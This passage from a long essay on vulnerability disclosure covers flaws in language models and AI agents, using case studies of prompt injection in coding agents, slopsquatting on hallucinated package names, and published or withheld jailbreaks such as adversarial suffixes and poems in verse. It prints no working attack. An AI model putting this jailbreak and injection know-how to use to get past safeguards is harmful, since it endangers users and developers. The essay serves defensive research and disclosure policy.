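**Extending the embargo** makes sense if the provider can describe what it has done so far and name a new date. Aim was right to wait for Microsoft, because if it had published after the April attempt, attackers could have read about a flaw that Microsoft had not finished fixing. But Gruss also worried that other companies' agents had the same weakness, and he hoped publication would make their vendors "wake up". Waiting for Microsoft delayed that warning. A finder who extends an embargo for one provider should consider warning the others privately.

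If the provider gives no date for a fix, or has already missed two, extending the disclosure deadline mainly spares it an awkward announcement and leaves users no safer.

**Going to a coordinator** is better when a provider is silent or several companies are involved. Microsoft's security response centre helped to notify vendors about *Whisper Leak*, so the coordinator can sometimes be a large company rather than a neutral body such as CERT/CC. For the misnamed add-ons, a coordinator could have brought GitHub, the model providers and the makers of assistants into one conversation, where it would have been harder for each to leave the problem to the others. But a coordinator cannot make anyone fix anything, and a provider that has read the report and considers the behaviour intended may not change its mind when CERT/CC sends the same report.

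*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a guide for researchers who work on language systems, recommends a similar order. Finders who can't complete coordinated disclosure should try to tell the other affected parties, then decide whether to go public, and explain their reasoning in their own paper. For open-weight models, the guide recommends making a best effort to alert the provider or the platform hosting the model.

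The team with the unanswered jailbreak report **published a warning without the working attack**. They named the affected companies and described how each had responded, but held back their findings for the time being because jailbreaks are complex to fix. Companies that build on these models learn from such a warning not to rely on the built-in safeguards alone. But outsiders cannot check the claim or test a defence against the attack. A provider can also dismiss the claim more easily without public evidence, although the finder can reduce this problem by letting a trusted third party reproduce the result.

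The team gave no date for releasing the rest. Setting no date may be wise for a jailbreak, since the providers may never completely fix it, but a finder in this position should at least decide what would lead her to release the material, such as someone else publishing it independently.

**Publishing in full** is easiest to justify once a fix has reached everyone. Without a fix, it makes sense mainly when people can protect themselves and need the details to do so. A developer who knows how a coding agent leaks passwords can block that route. The text of a universal jailbreak offers no similar protection, because the people it endangers usually aren't the ones running the model.

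A provider's refusal to fix a flaw is only a limited reason to publish exploitable details. A provider that calls the behaviour intended has a weak case for asking for secrecy, but its answer often reflects what its bounty covers rather than how dangerous the behaviour is. Its publication rules may also still apply to a rejected report. The finder should ask in writing whether the provider objects to publication, and keep the reply.

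### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, published 29 posts about flaws in AI products, most of them coding agents. According to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he had first reported the vulnerabilities to the vendors. Many fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored him for months, a few stopped responding, and some flaws were still unfixed when the series began.

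Rehberger says on the campaign's own site, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), that drawing attention to unresponsive vendors should "encourage accountability and timely action". This is the traditional argument for full disclosure, except that he gave the vendors a chance to act before he published. A vendor that had ignored a private report for months had a weak case for needing a few more weeks of silence.

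Rehberger writes that some vendors seemed unsure how to deal with prompt injection yet kept adding riskier features, which complicates the argument for publication. Publicity can push a company to make a repair it has neglected, but it does much less when the company has no repair to make, and in the meantime attackers can read the posts too. The case for publishing then depends on what users can do to protect themselves. They can switch off features that let an agent act without approval, keep the agent away from secrets, or choose another product. Rehberger also wants them to ask vendors whether a product can be secure at all.

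The post titles listed in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* give a rough idea of the results. Two contain CVE numbers, for Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and two more announce fixes in a coding agent called Amp Code. The other titles mention neither a CVE number nor a fix, though the posts themselves may describe fixes. How much the campaign itself achieved is also unclear. The vendors that Rehberger praised for their speed had acted before he published anything, perhaps because they knew he would, or perhaps because they always fix such flaws quickly.

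His approach is easiest to defend for flaws that vendors had already fixed, where other developers learned from the posts what to look for, and for unfixed flaws that users could guard against. According to its title, his post on Cline explains how readers can protect their data. Anyone who publishes an unfixed flaw should give users at least that much. Where he had no such advice, a warning that named the vendor and said how long it had gone without responding would have applied much of the same pressure without giving attackers a working example.

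## Estimating whether publication would do harm

Rehberger published flaws that vendors had left unfixed, betting that his posts would help users more than attackers. Anyone who publishes details of an unfixed flaw makes a similar bet, usually with little evidence about the outcome. Most research on this question concerns ordinary software. For language models, there seems to be only one direct test, which was possible because a researcher accidentally leaked a list of package names.

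### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (a data hazard), or a general idea from which a capable person could work out the details (an idea hazard). Drawing attention to the most dangerous part of what is already public can also increase a risk, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to consider, and it helps them to learn which ones worry the experts.

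Package hallucination involves all three. A list of invented names that anyone could register is a data hazard. The idea of registering them may have been a hazard in 2023, when Lanyado wrote about it, but slopsquatting, as the practice is called, now has its own Wikipedia entry, according to the blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). The attention hazard is easier to overlook. Models invent thousands of names, most of which rarely come up, so a finder who reports that five models all invent a certain name shows attackers which name is worth registering. In Churilov's data, the 104 names that all five models invented were less than 5% of the distinct invented names but accounted for 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package.

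The same reasoning can justify withholding material that is already public. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight open-weight models withstood known jailbreak techniques collected from published research, practitioners and community submissions. Across eleven techniques, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to nearly 19%. They published the rates and described the kinds of attack that worked best, but kept the prompts and the exact set of attacks private. They wanted to discourage developers from tuning their models to the test. They also wanted to limit the spread of usable techniques, and a tested selection is more useful to an attacker than the scattered literature it came from.

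Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can cause, but did not assess how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A provider that threatens a finder over a jailbreak could likewise draw more attention to the jailbreak.

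People can also use the phrase to avoid showing their evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for judging such claims, so that decisions to withhold are documented and others can contest them. The concern is reasonable, because outsiders already check little of this research. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and only one person classified the papers, but withholding data does more harm in a field where so little is checked.

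### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the fullest account of how to weigh publication's help to attackers against its help to defenders. They were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own versions anyway and that defenders needed the actual models to study. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often made sense for software bugs, but that nobody had shown they held for AI.

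Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers would have without the publication. Some would make the same discovery themselves, and others would hear of it from fellow attackers. Of the rest, some could not understand or apply what they read. Publication therefore most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made material such as code extends the zone to people with very little skill.

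Churilov's records give a rough idea of which attackers would gain little from a published list of hallucinated package names. Churilov's software estimated that all the model queries cost about $1,160. An organised criminal group could easily pay that, so the list would mainly save it time. A less organised attacker would gain much more, since registering a package takes no particular skill.

Publication helps defenders if it tells them something they did not know and could not easily have found out. They also need people to work on a solution, a solution that works, and a way to get it to everyone affected. Software bugs usually meet the last two conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete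 remedy was to give up master keys, which people found useful, and change the locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such a finding was normal.

The table applies these questions to an ordinary software bug and to two kinds of finding about language models.

| Question | Software bug | List of registrable package names | Universal jailbreak |
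|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often, and more easily now that they have AI | Yes, at modest cost | Some could, but certain techniques take experts months |
| Could an unskilled attacker use it? | Usually only with attack code | Yes | Yes, if the finder releases the prompts |
| Do defenders need it to be public? | Often, because many people run the software | Rarely, because the registry can work from a private copy | Rarely, though companies that build on the model need a warning |
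| Is there a fix? | Usually | The registry can block each name | Often only a partial one |
| Does the fix reach everyone? | Only those who install it | Yes, on that registry | Yes on the provider's servers, no for downloaded copies |

The package list does badly here even though it has the best fix of the three. Only one organisation can make the fix, and it does not need the list to be public. It may not need the list at all, since *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* suggests that a registry could spot some of the names in its own records of requests for missing packages. Publishing the names as a warning to developers would have some value, but few developers would check a list before every installation, and an attacker could use the same list to find names to exploit. Knowledge meant for defence can be easy to use for attack, a problem Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability.

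They tentatively conclude that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, mainly because AI can exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch, such as recognising a colleague by voice on the phone. That argument concerns people who use AI to do harm. It applies only partly to flaws in AI systems, because a provider can change a filter overnight. A jailbreak is therefore easier to deal with than the habit of trusting a familiar voice, but harder than a bug with a definite repair.

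More controversially, Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument, often made in the field, that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, the material comes out even if all of them would have preferred to hold it back. This is a good rule when researchers are predicting what others will publish, but it makes less sense when someone has already published the material, because keeping a second copy private protects hardly anyone. Even then, repeating the material can draw attention to it.

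Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out every benefit of publication unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. They mention that openness lets outsiders hold laboratories to account. A finder who concludes that publication would slightly increase misuse therefore still has to weigh that harm against what other people would learn.

### What publication did to software patches and attacks

For ordinary software, publicity appears to make vendors patch faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate the effect. Once a vulnerability was public, they estimated, the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors were quicker to patch severe vulnerabilities and slower to patch those that CERT had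 not disclosed. They may have taken CERT's warnings more seriously, but CERT may also have chosen to disclose the most important vulnerabilities.

Vulnerabilities were not made public or kept secret at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups. A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalyses the same data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and shows how much the adjustment can matter. Before any adjustment, vendors took longer to patch public vulnerabilities than secret ones. The blogger suggests that finders tended to report the most severe vulnerabilities privately and that vendors dealt with those first.

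After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger calculated that private reporting lengthened the wait by 35%, or by 63% in a later version. These figures deserve little weight. The blogger calls the first model's quality very poor and seems to have read its result backwards. In this type of model, a positive coefficient normally means that the patch came sooner, but the blogger takes the positive coefficient for private reporting to mean a longer wait. The 2010 estimate is better evidence, but it comes from a period when vendors were under much less pressure to patch.

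Faster patches are only useful if publication does not attract too many attacks in the meantime. Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that attacks on a secret vulnerability rose slowly until it became public, then fell rapidly. Patching a vulnerability that was already public reduced attacks, at least at first, but when a vendor patched one that had been secret, attacks spiked before declining. Attackers presumably learned from the patch where to look, the same problem that led Silvanovich to stop waiting 30 days after a patch.

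A patch also doesn't protect people who don't install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a later study covering 15 months. For about nine of those months, attackers exploited vulnerabilities at a higher rate than defenders patched them. The researchers thought the timing of attack code's release could give either side the advantage.

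### Why these results carry over poorly to models

The economic case for publication assumes that the vendor has a fix it could make sooner. Suppose a vendor has a 20% chance of fixing a flaw in any given month. If publicity multiplies the underlying rate by two and a half, the monthly chance rises to about 43%, and the typical wait falls from about three months to between five and six weeks. If nobody knows how to fix the flaw properly and the monthly chance is only 1%, the same multiplication raises it to 2.5%. The typical wait then falls from nearly six years to a little over two, and attackers would have the details for all of that time.

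These figures are invented, and a provider under pressure might assign more people to an unsolved problem. But package hallucination looks more like the second case, because publicity since 2023 has not produced a fix.

Publicity also works best when everyone knows who should respond. The researchers who reported misnamed add-ons wrote to eleven organisations, several of which said someone else should respond. Publishing the details would have embarrassed all eleven a little without making any one of them responsible.

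Another difference from software is that users of a model on the provider's own servers cannot put off a patch for months, so attackers have less time to exploit a published flaw. With open-weight models, attackers have more time than they do with software. The effect of publication would also be harder to measure than it was for software. Arora and colleagues could record the date of a patch, but if a provider reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 20%, it is unclear whether that counts as a fix.

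### How the list of names became public

Churilov's list of the names that all five models had invented could be used to measure at least one of these effects directly. Churilov intended to give the registries a private period before publishing anything, but that period lasted only one day.

- **April 29, 2026:** Churilov sends the list to PyPI's security staff and to Socket.
- **April 30:** Churilov adds the list to a public code repository by mistake. A copy also goes into an open research archive.
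- **May 16 and June 11:** The first two versions of Churilov's paper appear, each printing some of the names.
- **July 23:** Churilov notices the mistake and tells Socket.
- **July 26:** Somebody makes a public copy of the repository.
- **August:** The list disappears from the current version of the repository, but anyone can still find it in the repository's history and in the archive.
- **November 7:** Churilov deletes the list from the history, restricts the archived files, asks GitHub to remove its cached copies and tells PyPI.

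The copy from July 26 still exists, so Churilov treats the list as permanently public. The list was exposed for 191 days, 107 of them after Churilov noticed the leak. Making the whole repository private on July 23, the day Churilov noticed, would probably have prevented that copy. A finder who discovers a leak should cut off access first, tell every recipient the same day, and clean up the history afterwards.

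### Comparing leaked names with unpublished ones

The leak produced a natural experiment, an accidental situation that resembles a planned test. If publishing hallucinated names leads people to register them, people should have registered more of the leaked names than of similar names that stayed private. Churilov says the list did not stay public for this purpose.

Before checking either registry, Churilov wrote down the groups, the definitions and the main test. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder for a researcher to pick whichever comparison gives the most attractive answer. Churilov also logged 20 later decisions and changes. Nineteen came before anyone had seen how the groups compared, and the last was a safety check after the analysis. However, the plan was in a private repository, so readers have to trust Churilov about the dates.

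For the main test, Churilov compared the leaked names with unpublished names that exactly four of the models had invented. Comparing them with all the others could mislead, because all five models had invented every leaked name, which might make those names more attractive to an attacker even if nobody had published them. Churilov also limited the comparison to names of similar length that the models had used about equally often. This left 87 leaked names and 101 unpublished ones, and Churilov counted how many in each group somebody had registered by November 7.

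| Comparison | Leaked | Unpublished | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar names (main test) | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 | −2.0 (−6.9 to +2.5) |
| All names | 1 of 104 | 24 of 2,178 | −0.1 (−1.1 to +4.2) |

In both comparisons, people had registered slightly fewer of the leaked names, but chance could easily explain the differences. People registered about 1% of the names in each full group within roughly six months. For the unpublished names, the first registration came 13 days after the leak and half came within 89 days, so a registry that wants to block such names would need to act quickly.

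Churilov does not treat the 24 unpublished names as proof that attackers make their own lists. Of these packages, 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect, one was an empty package whose owner said it reserved the name, and one had contained malware. Some of the 22 may be ordinary packages, since developers choose plausible names for real software and models invent plausible names too.

### How much the result can support

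The study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Churilov calculated that if 1% of names would have been claimed anyway, publication would have had to raise the share to about 10.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The test would probably have missed a threefold increase from 1% to 3%.

The 10.5% describes how sensitive the test was before Churilov had any results, so it doesn't conflict with the interval in the table. The interval shows which differences are reasonably compatible with the results, and these don't include an increase of more than 2.5 points.

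An increase of 2.5 percentage points, the largest the interval allows, would mean about 2.6 extra registrations on average across all 104 leaked names. Only one of those names was registered in the period, and the data are also compatible with no effect.

Even that limit depends a little on chance. Somebody happened to register two of the comparison names, which makes the leaked names look safer. If nobody had, the same formula would have given an upper limit of about 4.2 points, or between four and five extra registrations.

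Many of the leaked names were also never available to register. Judging by the earlier reviews by PyPI and Socket, an outsider could have registered between 20 and 53 of the 104. If all 2.6 expected registrations fell among those, the upper limit would be 5% to 13% of the available names. Nobody has checked how many of the comparison names were available, so the groups may differ in this way too.

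The groups also differed in a way that Churilov could not remove. PyPI and Socket had received the leaked names the day before the leak, but not the others. If PyPI had blocked some names after its review, this could have cancelled out any effect of publication. Churilov does not report that PyPI did so.

The biggest limitation is that hardly anyone seems to have seen the list. People or automated systems downloaded the archive 20 times, and the repository has one known public copy. Churilov does not know how many people viewed the repository. In Bostrom's terms, the data were public but attracted little attention. An attacker had to come across the file, recognise what it was and decide to use it. If a finder deliberately published a list under a title that explained its purpose, it would reach many more people.

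Somebody registered one of the 13 names printed in the paper, 47 days after it appeared there, but nobody registered any of the 91 leaked names that were only in the file. This is weak evidence that visibility matters, since a single registration could well be chance. The registered package was empty when Churilov examined its contents without installing it, so its owner may have been a researcher or somebody trying to keep attackers out.

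The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that leaving such a list in a little-known repository for six months did not set off a rush to register the names. It gives a finder who has leaked something similar some reason not to panic. It is weak evidence for publishing a list on purpose, and it has almost no bearing on jailbreaks, because an attacker can use a published prompt immediately and without leaving a public record.

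### Names with a history of malware

Attackers have already used some of the package names that models recommend. Churilov found at least 23 that had belonged to malicious packages before the study began, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The registries had removed those packages, but the models still suggested the names. In one further case, somebody registered a malicious package under a name that the models had already invented.

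Churilov regards such names as natural targets for slopsquatting. The 13 on npm are less exposed, because npm has replaced the packages with its own placeholders and nobody else can use the names. The ten PyPI packages are gone, and somebody could claim their names again unless PyPI has blocked them. Another 15 npm names belonged to packages that are no longer available, and two of those also have malware records.

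The history does not show that attackers chose these names because of language models. Some of the packages may simply have imitated real software, and the models may have learned the names from pages that mentioned them. A developer who follows the models' advice faces the same risk either way.

Selecting from public information can also create a hazard, as with these names. Databases of malicious packages publish them deliberately because companies need them to check their own software. A list of the names that models still recommend would add only one fact about each, but an attacker could use it to learn which ones might still bring in victims. A finder can publish the number of names on the list and send the names themselves to the registry.

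### Why one registration could matter

Whether openness justifies two or three extra registrations depends on what the packages contain and how many people install them, and both vary enormously. A package containing malware, for example, does no harm if nobody installs it.

Some names do attract downloads. The malicious npm package that Durnas describes was still getting 233 downloads a week in February 2026, or about 6,000 in six months if that rate held. Lanyado's empty package got at least 15,000 in about three months. Automated systems may account for most of these downloads, but if even one in a hundred was to a developer's working machine, the first package would have reached about 60 machines in six months and the second about 150 in about three months.

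Each of those machines could give an attacker access to others. Durnas explains that malicious packages commonly steal whatever credentials they find during installation, including developers' credentials for cloud services and for publishing on npm. Someone who steals a developer's publishing credentials may be able to put malware into a package that thousands of other people already trust. The worst outcome of a single registration is therefore far worse than the average one, so the average is a poor guide to whether the risk is acceptable.

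The leaked list also contained the names with the widest reach, since all five models invented them. Churilov's test counted every registration equally, whether it was an empty package or a successful attack.

A finder can compare this with what publication would add. Suppose she thinks there is a one in twenty chance that releasing a list would lead to one malicious registration that would not otherwise happen. She might accept that risk if thousands of developers could use the information to protect themselves. But for a list of open names, the main protection is for the registry to block them, which it can do from a private copy. A one in twenty chance of infecting even a few dozen machines is then hard to justify, because the public would gain so little.

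## Choosing which artefacts to release

A paper about a flaw usually comes with code, data and examples, and a finder who publishes has to choose which of these to release. Some help readers check the result much more than they help attackers. Spracklen and colleagues released most of their material on package hallucination but withheld the master list of invented package names and the detailed results of their 30 tests, which they offer to "verified researchers" on request.

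| Artefact | What it adds to verification | What it adds to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Readers can check the arithmetic and compare studies | Very little |
| Measurement code | Shows exactly what the researchers counted, and lets others repeat it | Saves an attacker some programming |
| Prompts | Others can run the same test on another model | Little for ordinary questions, a great deal for jailbreaks |
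| Raw outputs | Others can recount the results and find mistakes | Nearly as much as a list of names, because the names are in them |
| Working attack inputs | Others can confirm that the attack works and test a fix | People with no skill can use them at once |
| List of exploitable targets | Others can check each entry | An attacker can go straight to the targets |
| Mitigation data | Others can test the remedy | Very little |

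### Code, prompts and retrained models

Spracklen and colleagues released a single script that generates code samples from a given model, checks the package names and saves the results. It is probably the most useful thing they released for other researchers. They also released both sets of prompts. Churilov reused the prompts unchanged and followed their approach to extracting names, so an independent researcher could repeat the study on newer models without the secret list.

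The prompts are safe to publish because they are ordinary programming questions, and a model can invent a package without a special prompt. Privacy was a bigger concern, since about half came from Stack Overflow. The researchers collected only the questions, not the answers or any information about the people who asked them.

The mitigation material consists of two retrained models, a database of facts about real packages, and the code for testing each remedy. It helps defenders and contains no invented names. Developers also have good reason to test the remedies themselves. Retraining lowered one model's score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Supplying facts from the database with each question required no retraining and cut another model's hallucination rate from 26.28% to 13.40%.

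Raw outputs are harder to release safely. Spracklen and colleagues also promised to publish the "generated code", and mention 586,000 samples. If these include the samples with invented packages, anyone can recover the names by comparing the code with a registry's list, so withholding the master list achieved little. The samples they used for retraining would be safer to release, because they had already filtered out the invented packages.

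### How much the secret list protects

An attacker can run the released script and make a new list. A version that reported only totals would be little safer, since most people who can run the script can also edit it.

A fresh run on the same model would recover many of the names that models keep recommending and miss many that appeared only once. The new list would therefore differ from the old one, but mostly in names that are of little use to an attacker.

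Withholding the list still forces an attacker to spend time and money. It also protects names generated by commercial models that have since changed, although fewer developers will now receive those names. The decision seems justified only because the public would gain little from the 205,474 names, and nobody should rely on it to prevent an attack.

DepScope made the opposite choice with its *AI Hallucination Corpus*, a public list of 162 invented package names across 18 package systems. The company updates the list daily from real traffic and puts it in the public domain so that makers of coding tools can block the names. It argues that attackers already know about slopsquatting. They do, but the list also gives them the names that coding agents are currently requesting. It protects only people whose tools check it, while any attacker can use it. A service that let toolmakers check one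 name at a time would provide much of the same benefit without releasing the whole list.

### Churilov's corrections

Withholding data makes errors harder to find, and Churilov's first three versions contained several. The November recheck removed about a third of the candidate names, leaving 2,282 of 3,445, and cut the number of names that all five models had invented from 127 to 104. The 127 was also a miscount, because the stored data contained 139 shared names. The earlier versions reported error rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, but the same method gives 4.61% to 6.08% on the stored data. The difference is trivial, but it means the published numbers did not come from exactly the data that Churilov kept.

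Outsiders could have caught some of these errors without the names.

| Error in the earlier versions | What someone needed to notice it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model gave 39,975 answers to 39,969 prompts, at one answer each | The published totals |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 supposedly used extended thinking | The published code |
| Correct imports of real packages counted as inventions | The method to suspect it, the names to measure it |
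| Some "invented" packages already existed | The names and a registry lookup |
| 109 shared Python names instead of 121 | The stored results |

Rerunning the released code would not have exposed the mistake about imports, because the code would have repeated it. An expert might have suspected it from the description of the method, since Spracklen and colleagues had avoided import statements for this reason. But only someone with the names could have found that the mistake accounted for 26 of the shared ones.

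Two organisations did have the names. Socket caught both npm names that the recheck later removed. PyPI's staff had the Python names, but Churilov had asked them which ones an outsider could register. An outsider may be able to register a name even when the import is correct, so the staff had no particular reason to look for this mistake.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper printed 18 of the shared names, ten of them in a table. Five of the 18 have since dropped out of the set. Printing the names could also have helped, because a reader who looked them up in May might have found the problem six months sooner. But the 13 names still in the set are now permanently public, and somebody has registered one of them.

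In version 4, Churilov gives four real examples without printing a name that an outsider could register. Every invented name in them begins with an npm prefix that already belongs to someone, so nobody else can publish a package under that prefix. Churilov also gives the identifier of each prompt so that readers can find the question in the public dataset. The examples are not typical, because all five models had higher error rates in Python, but all four examples concern JavaScript, since PyPI has no such prefixes. Even so, using protected names is a better choice than printing the most frequent ones, and other researchers could do the same.

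A finder could also release the results with a number in place of each invented name. Readers could then recount the names and the overlap between models, which would have exposed the miscount of Python names. She should leave the prompt identifiers out of that file, because the prompts are public and an attacker could otherwise look up which one produces a widely shared name and give it to a model.

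Churilov removed the leaked list by rewriting the repository's history. This also made verification harder, because references in earlier versions of the paper to particular versions of the code no longer work.

### Access on request

Both studies offer the withheld data to verified researchers. Neither defines who counts as verified or promises an answer by a certain date. Applicants who want to check the work need approval from the people who did it, who may be slow to help a critic or may have since changed jobs.

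Earlier versions of Churilov's paper said that the raw answers were in an access-controlled archive. Churilov corrects this in version 4, acknowledging that the answers were never deposited, and now offers the database by email. Readers could have discovered the error only by asking for the data.

Neither paper reports how many people have applied or what happened to their requests, so there is little evidence about how well such arrangements work. A finder could make her arrangement more credible by depositing the data with an archive or another university that can grant access without her. She could also publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, as Churilov did for the plan of the recheck. An approved researcher could then confirm that the data are the ones behind the paper, though not that they are right. The hash should cover the whole file,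 because an attacker could check guesses against separate hashes of each name.

### What conferences require

Reviewers can check withheld material before publication if the conference arranges it. Spracklen and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, when its open science policy was new. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* required researchers to make their results available or explain why they could not.

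USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* was stricter for 2026. Researchers who did not share their artefacts could lose their place even after the conference had accepted their paper. They could withhold material for ethical reasons, such as zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet), but had to release everything else. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, they also had to justify the exception when they submitted the paper, and if the reviewers were not persuaded, they had to share the material or have the paper rejected.

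For 2027, USENIX lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for not publishing an artefact. It still asks researchers to submit such material if they can, so that the assigned reviewers can examine it in confidence. This is sensible for a list of names or a set of jailbreaks. Reviewers who had the names might have caught Churilov's mistake about imports, although they have limited time and the rules do not require them to redo the analysis.

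Two other changes for 2027 are less helpful. The conference now only strongly encourages a section on ethics, which used to be mandatory, though reviewers must still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. It has also stopped accepting replications. Churilov's study is a replication, and so is much of the work that would show whether withheld data were sound.

The 2026 instructions asked for a permanent link on an archive such as Zenodo and did not accept GitHub. A permanent copy helps others verify the work but makes mistakes hard to undo, so a finder should search the files for names and attack prompts before depositing them. If a provider needs more time, the finder can ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper until the conference opens on August 11, 2027, which could add almost seven months for papers from the first submission round.

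Machine-learning conferences have generally been less strict. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest, had researchers complete a checklist that asked about code, data and safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. They could withhold their code if they gave a reason. ICLR, another large conference, encouraged but did not require statements on ethics and reproducibility that year.

### Jailbreaks, published and withheld

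The most influential open release of a jailbreak came in July 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They included some working examples and released code that automatically searches for text that defeats a model's safeguards. They told the affected companies before publishing, and argued in the paper that the technique was straightforward and that any determined team would have found it.

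Zou and colleagues released the code for their attack in 2023. Other researchers could then repeat the attack, and it became a standard test for new defences. However, anyone else could use the code too. The companies were able to block the printed examples quickly, but the code could produce more. Zou and colleagues had a reasonable case for releasing it at the time, when chatbots could give an attacker less help than they can now. The same release today would need a stronger justification.

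*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports that requests written as verse got past the safeguards of 25 models 62% of the time on average, but the researchers withheld the poems. Three open-weight models judged whether each answer was unsafe, and the researchers compared a sample of these judgements with human ones.

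Without the poems, a reader can't tell whether the request in verse was the same as the plain one, or whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. An outsider could write and test new poems, but if those failed, it would prove little, because the originals might have worked better. These doubts matter more for a claim as broad as "universal".

The secrecy also doesn't protect very much. The paper's title reveals the idea, and about 43% of requests succeeded when the researchers converted them into verse automatically. Withholding the poems therefore mainly denies attackers the more effective handmade versions. Bisconti and colleagues would have had a stronger case for secrecy if an independent laboratory had received the poems and confirmed their success rate, because the public would then have had some evidence beyond the researchers' word.

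### Keeping attacks back to test the fix

Transluce's disclosure policy has five exceptions, two of which directly affect which details of an attack to release. One covers information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or sexual imagery of children. In those cases, Transluce may give the provider more detail than it gives the public.

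The other exception protects the evaluation. Transluce tries to publish specific, representative and reproducible examples, but may hold back some attack strings to check whether the provider has fixed the broader problem. Suppose a finder has 100 prompts that defeat a safeguard, gives the provider 80 chosen at random and keeps 20. After the fix, all 80 fail but 12 of the other 20 still work. The provider has probably blocked the examples without fixing the weakness. The finder could not have learned this from these prompts if the provider had received all 100.

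The finder can use the reserved prompts only once or twice, because testing them on the provider's servers reveals them to the provider. She should tell the provider that she has kept some back, and why. Otherwise its staff may think they have seen all the prompts and wonder why she disputes the fix.

If a researcher withholds a random fifth of the prompts, readers lose little, since the rest still represent the whole set. If she withholds the most effective ones, the published examples will make the flaw look milder than it is, so she should report the success rates of both the published and the withheld prompts.

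### Open-weight models

Transluce's exception for harmful information applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. A finder can usually release more about a commercial model once the provider has fixed it. A flaw in an open-weight model may never be fixed in every copy, because people can keep running the old version. The strings that Zou and colleagues printed in 2023 presumably still work on any surviving copies of the models they attacked.

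Results on open-weight models are easier to verify without releasing the prompts publicly. An independent checker can download the same parameters and run the withheld prompts years later, whereas a provider may change or retire a commercial model within months. A finder can therefore publish the exact model version and the success rate, and give the prompts only to one or two trusted laboratories.

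A researcher should not assume that an attack on an open-weight model endangers only that model's users. Zou and colleagues developed their attack on open-weight models and found that it often worked on commercial ones. If she releases her attack prompts because the open model is old and little used, she may give attackers a method that works on other models.

A researcher may never have a good reason to publish prompts that elicit dangerous biological knowledge. She could release prompts that exploit milder flaws when someone else has already published them, or when hardly anyone uses the affected model and she has checked that current models resist the attack.

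Package hallucination is easier to handle. The registry can block an invented name even if old copies of a model still generate it, and developers can switch to a better version. The two retrained models that Spracklen and colleagues promised to release are also open-weight. Releasing them would not fix existing copies, but it would give people a safer replacement that writes somewhat worse code.

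### Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI

A larger dispute over withholding began in December 2026, about flaws that AI had found in cryptography rather than flaws in AI. Earlier that year, Google had tried a new way to prove that cryptography was vulnerable while withholding the details. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported that a future quantum computer could break a widely used kind of cryptography with far fewer resources than people had thought. They withheld the circuits, the instructions such a computer would run, because replacing the cryptography is slow and difficult. They also worried that unsupported claims could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the circuits exist without seeing them.

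Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's checking program to forge a proof of a better result than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had published the program with good documentation, so open code again helped outsiders find mistakes. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs do not replace eventual disclosure.

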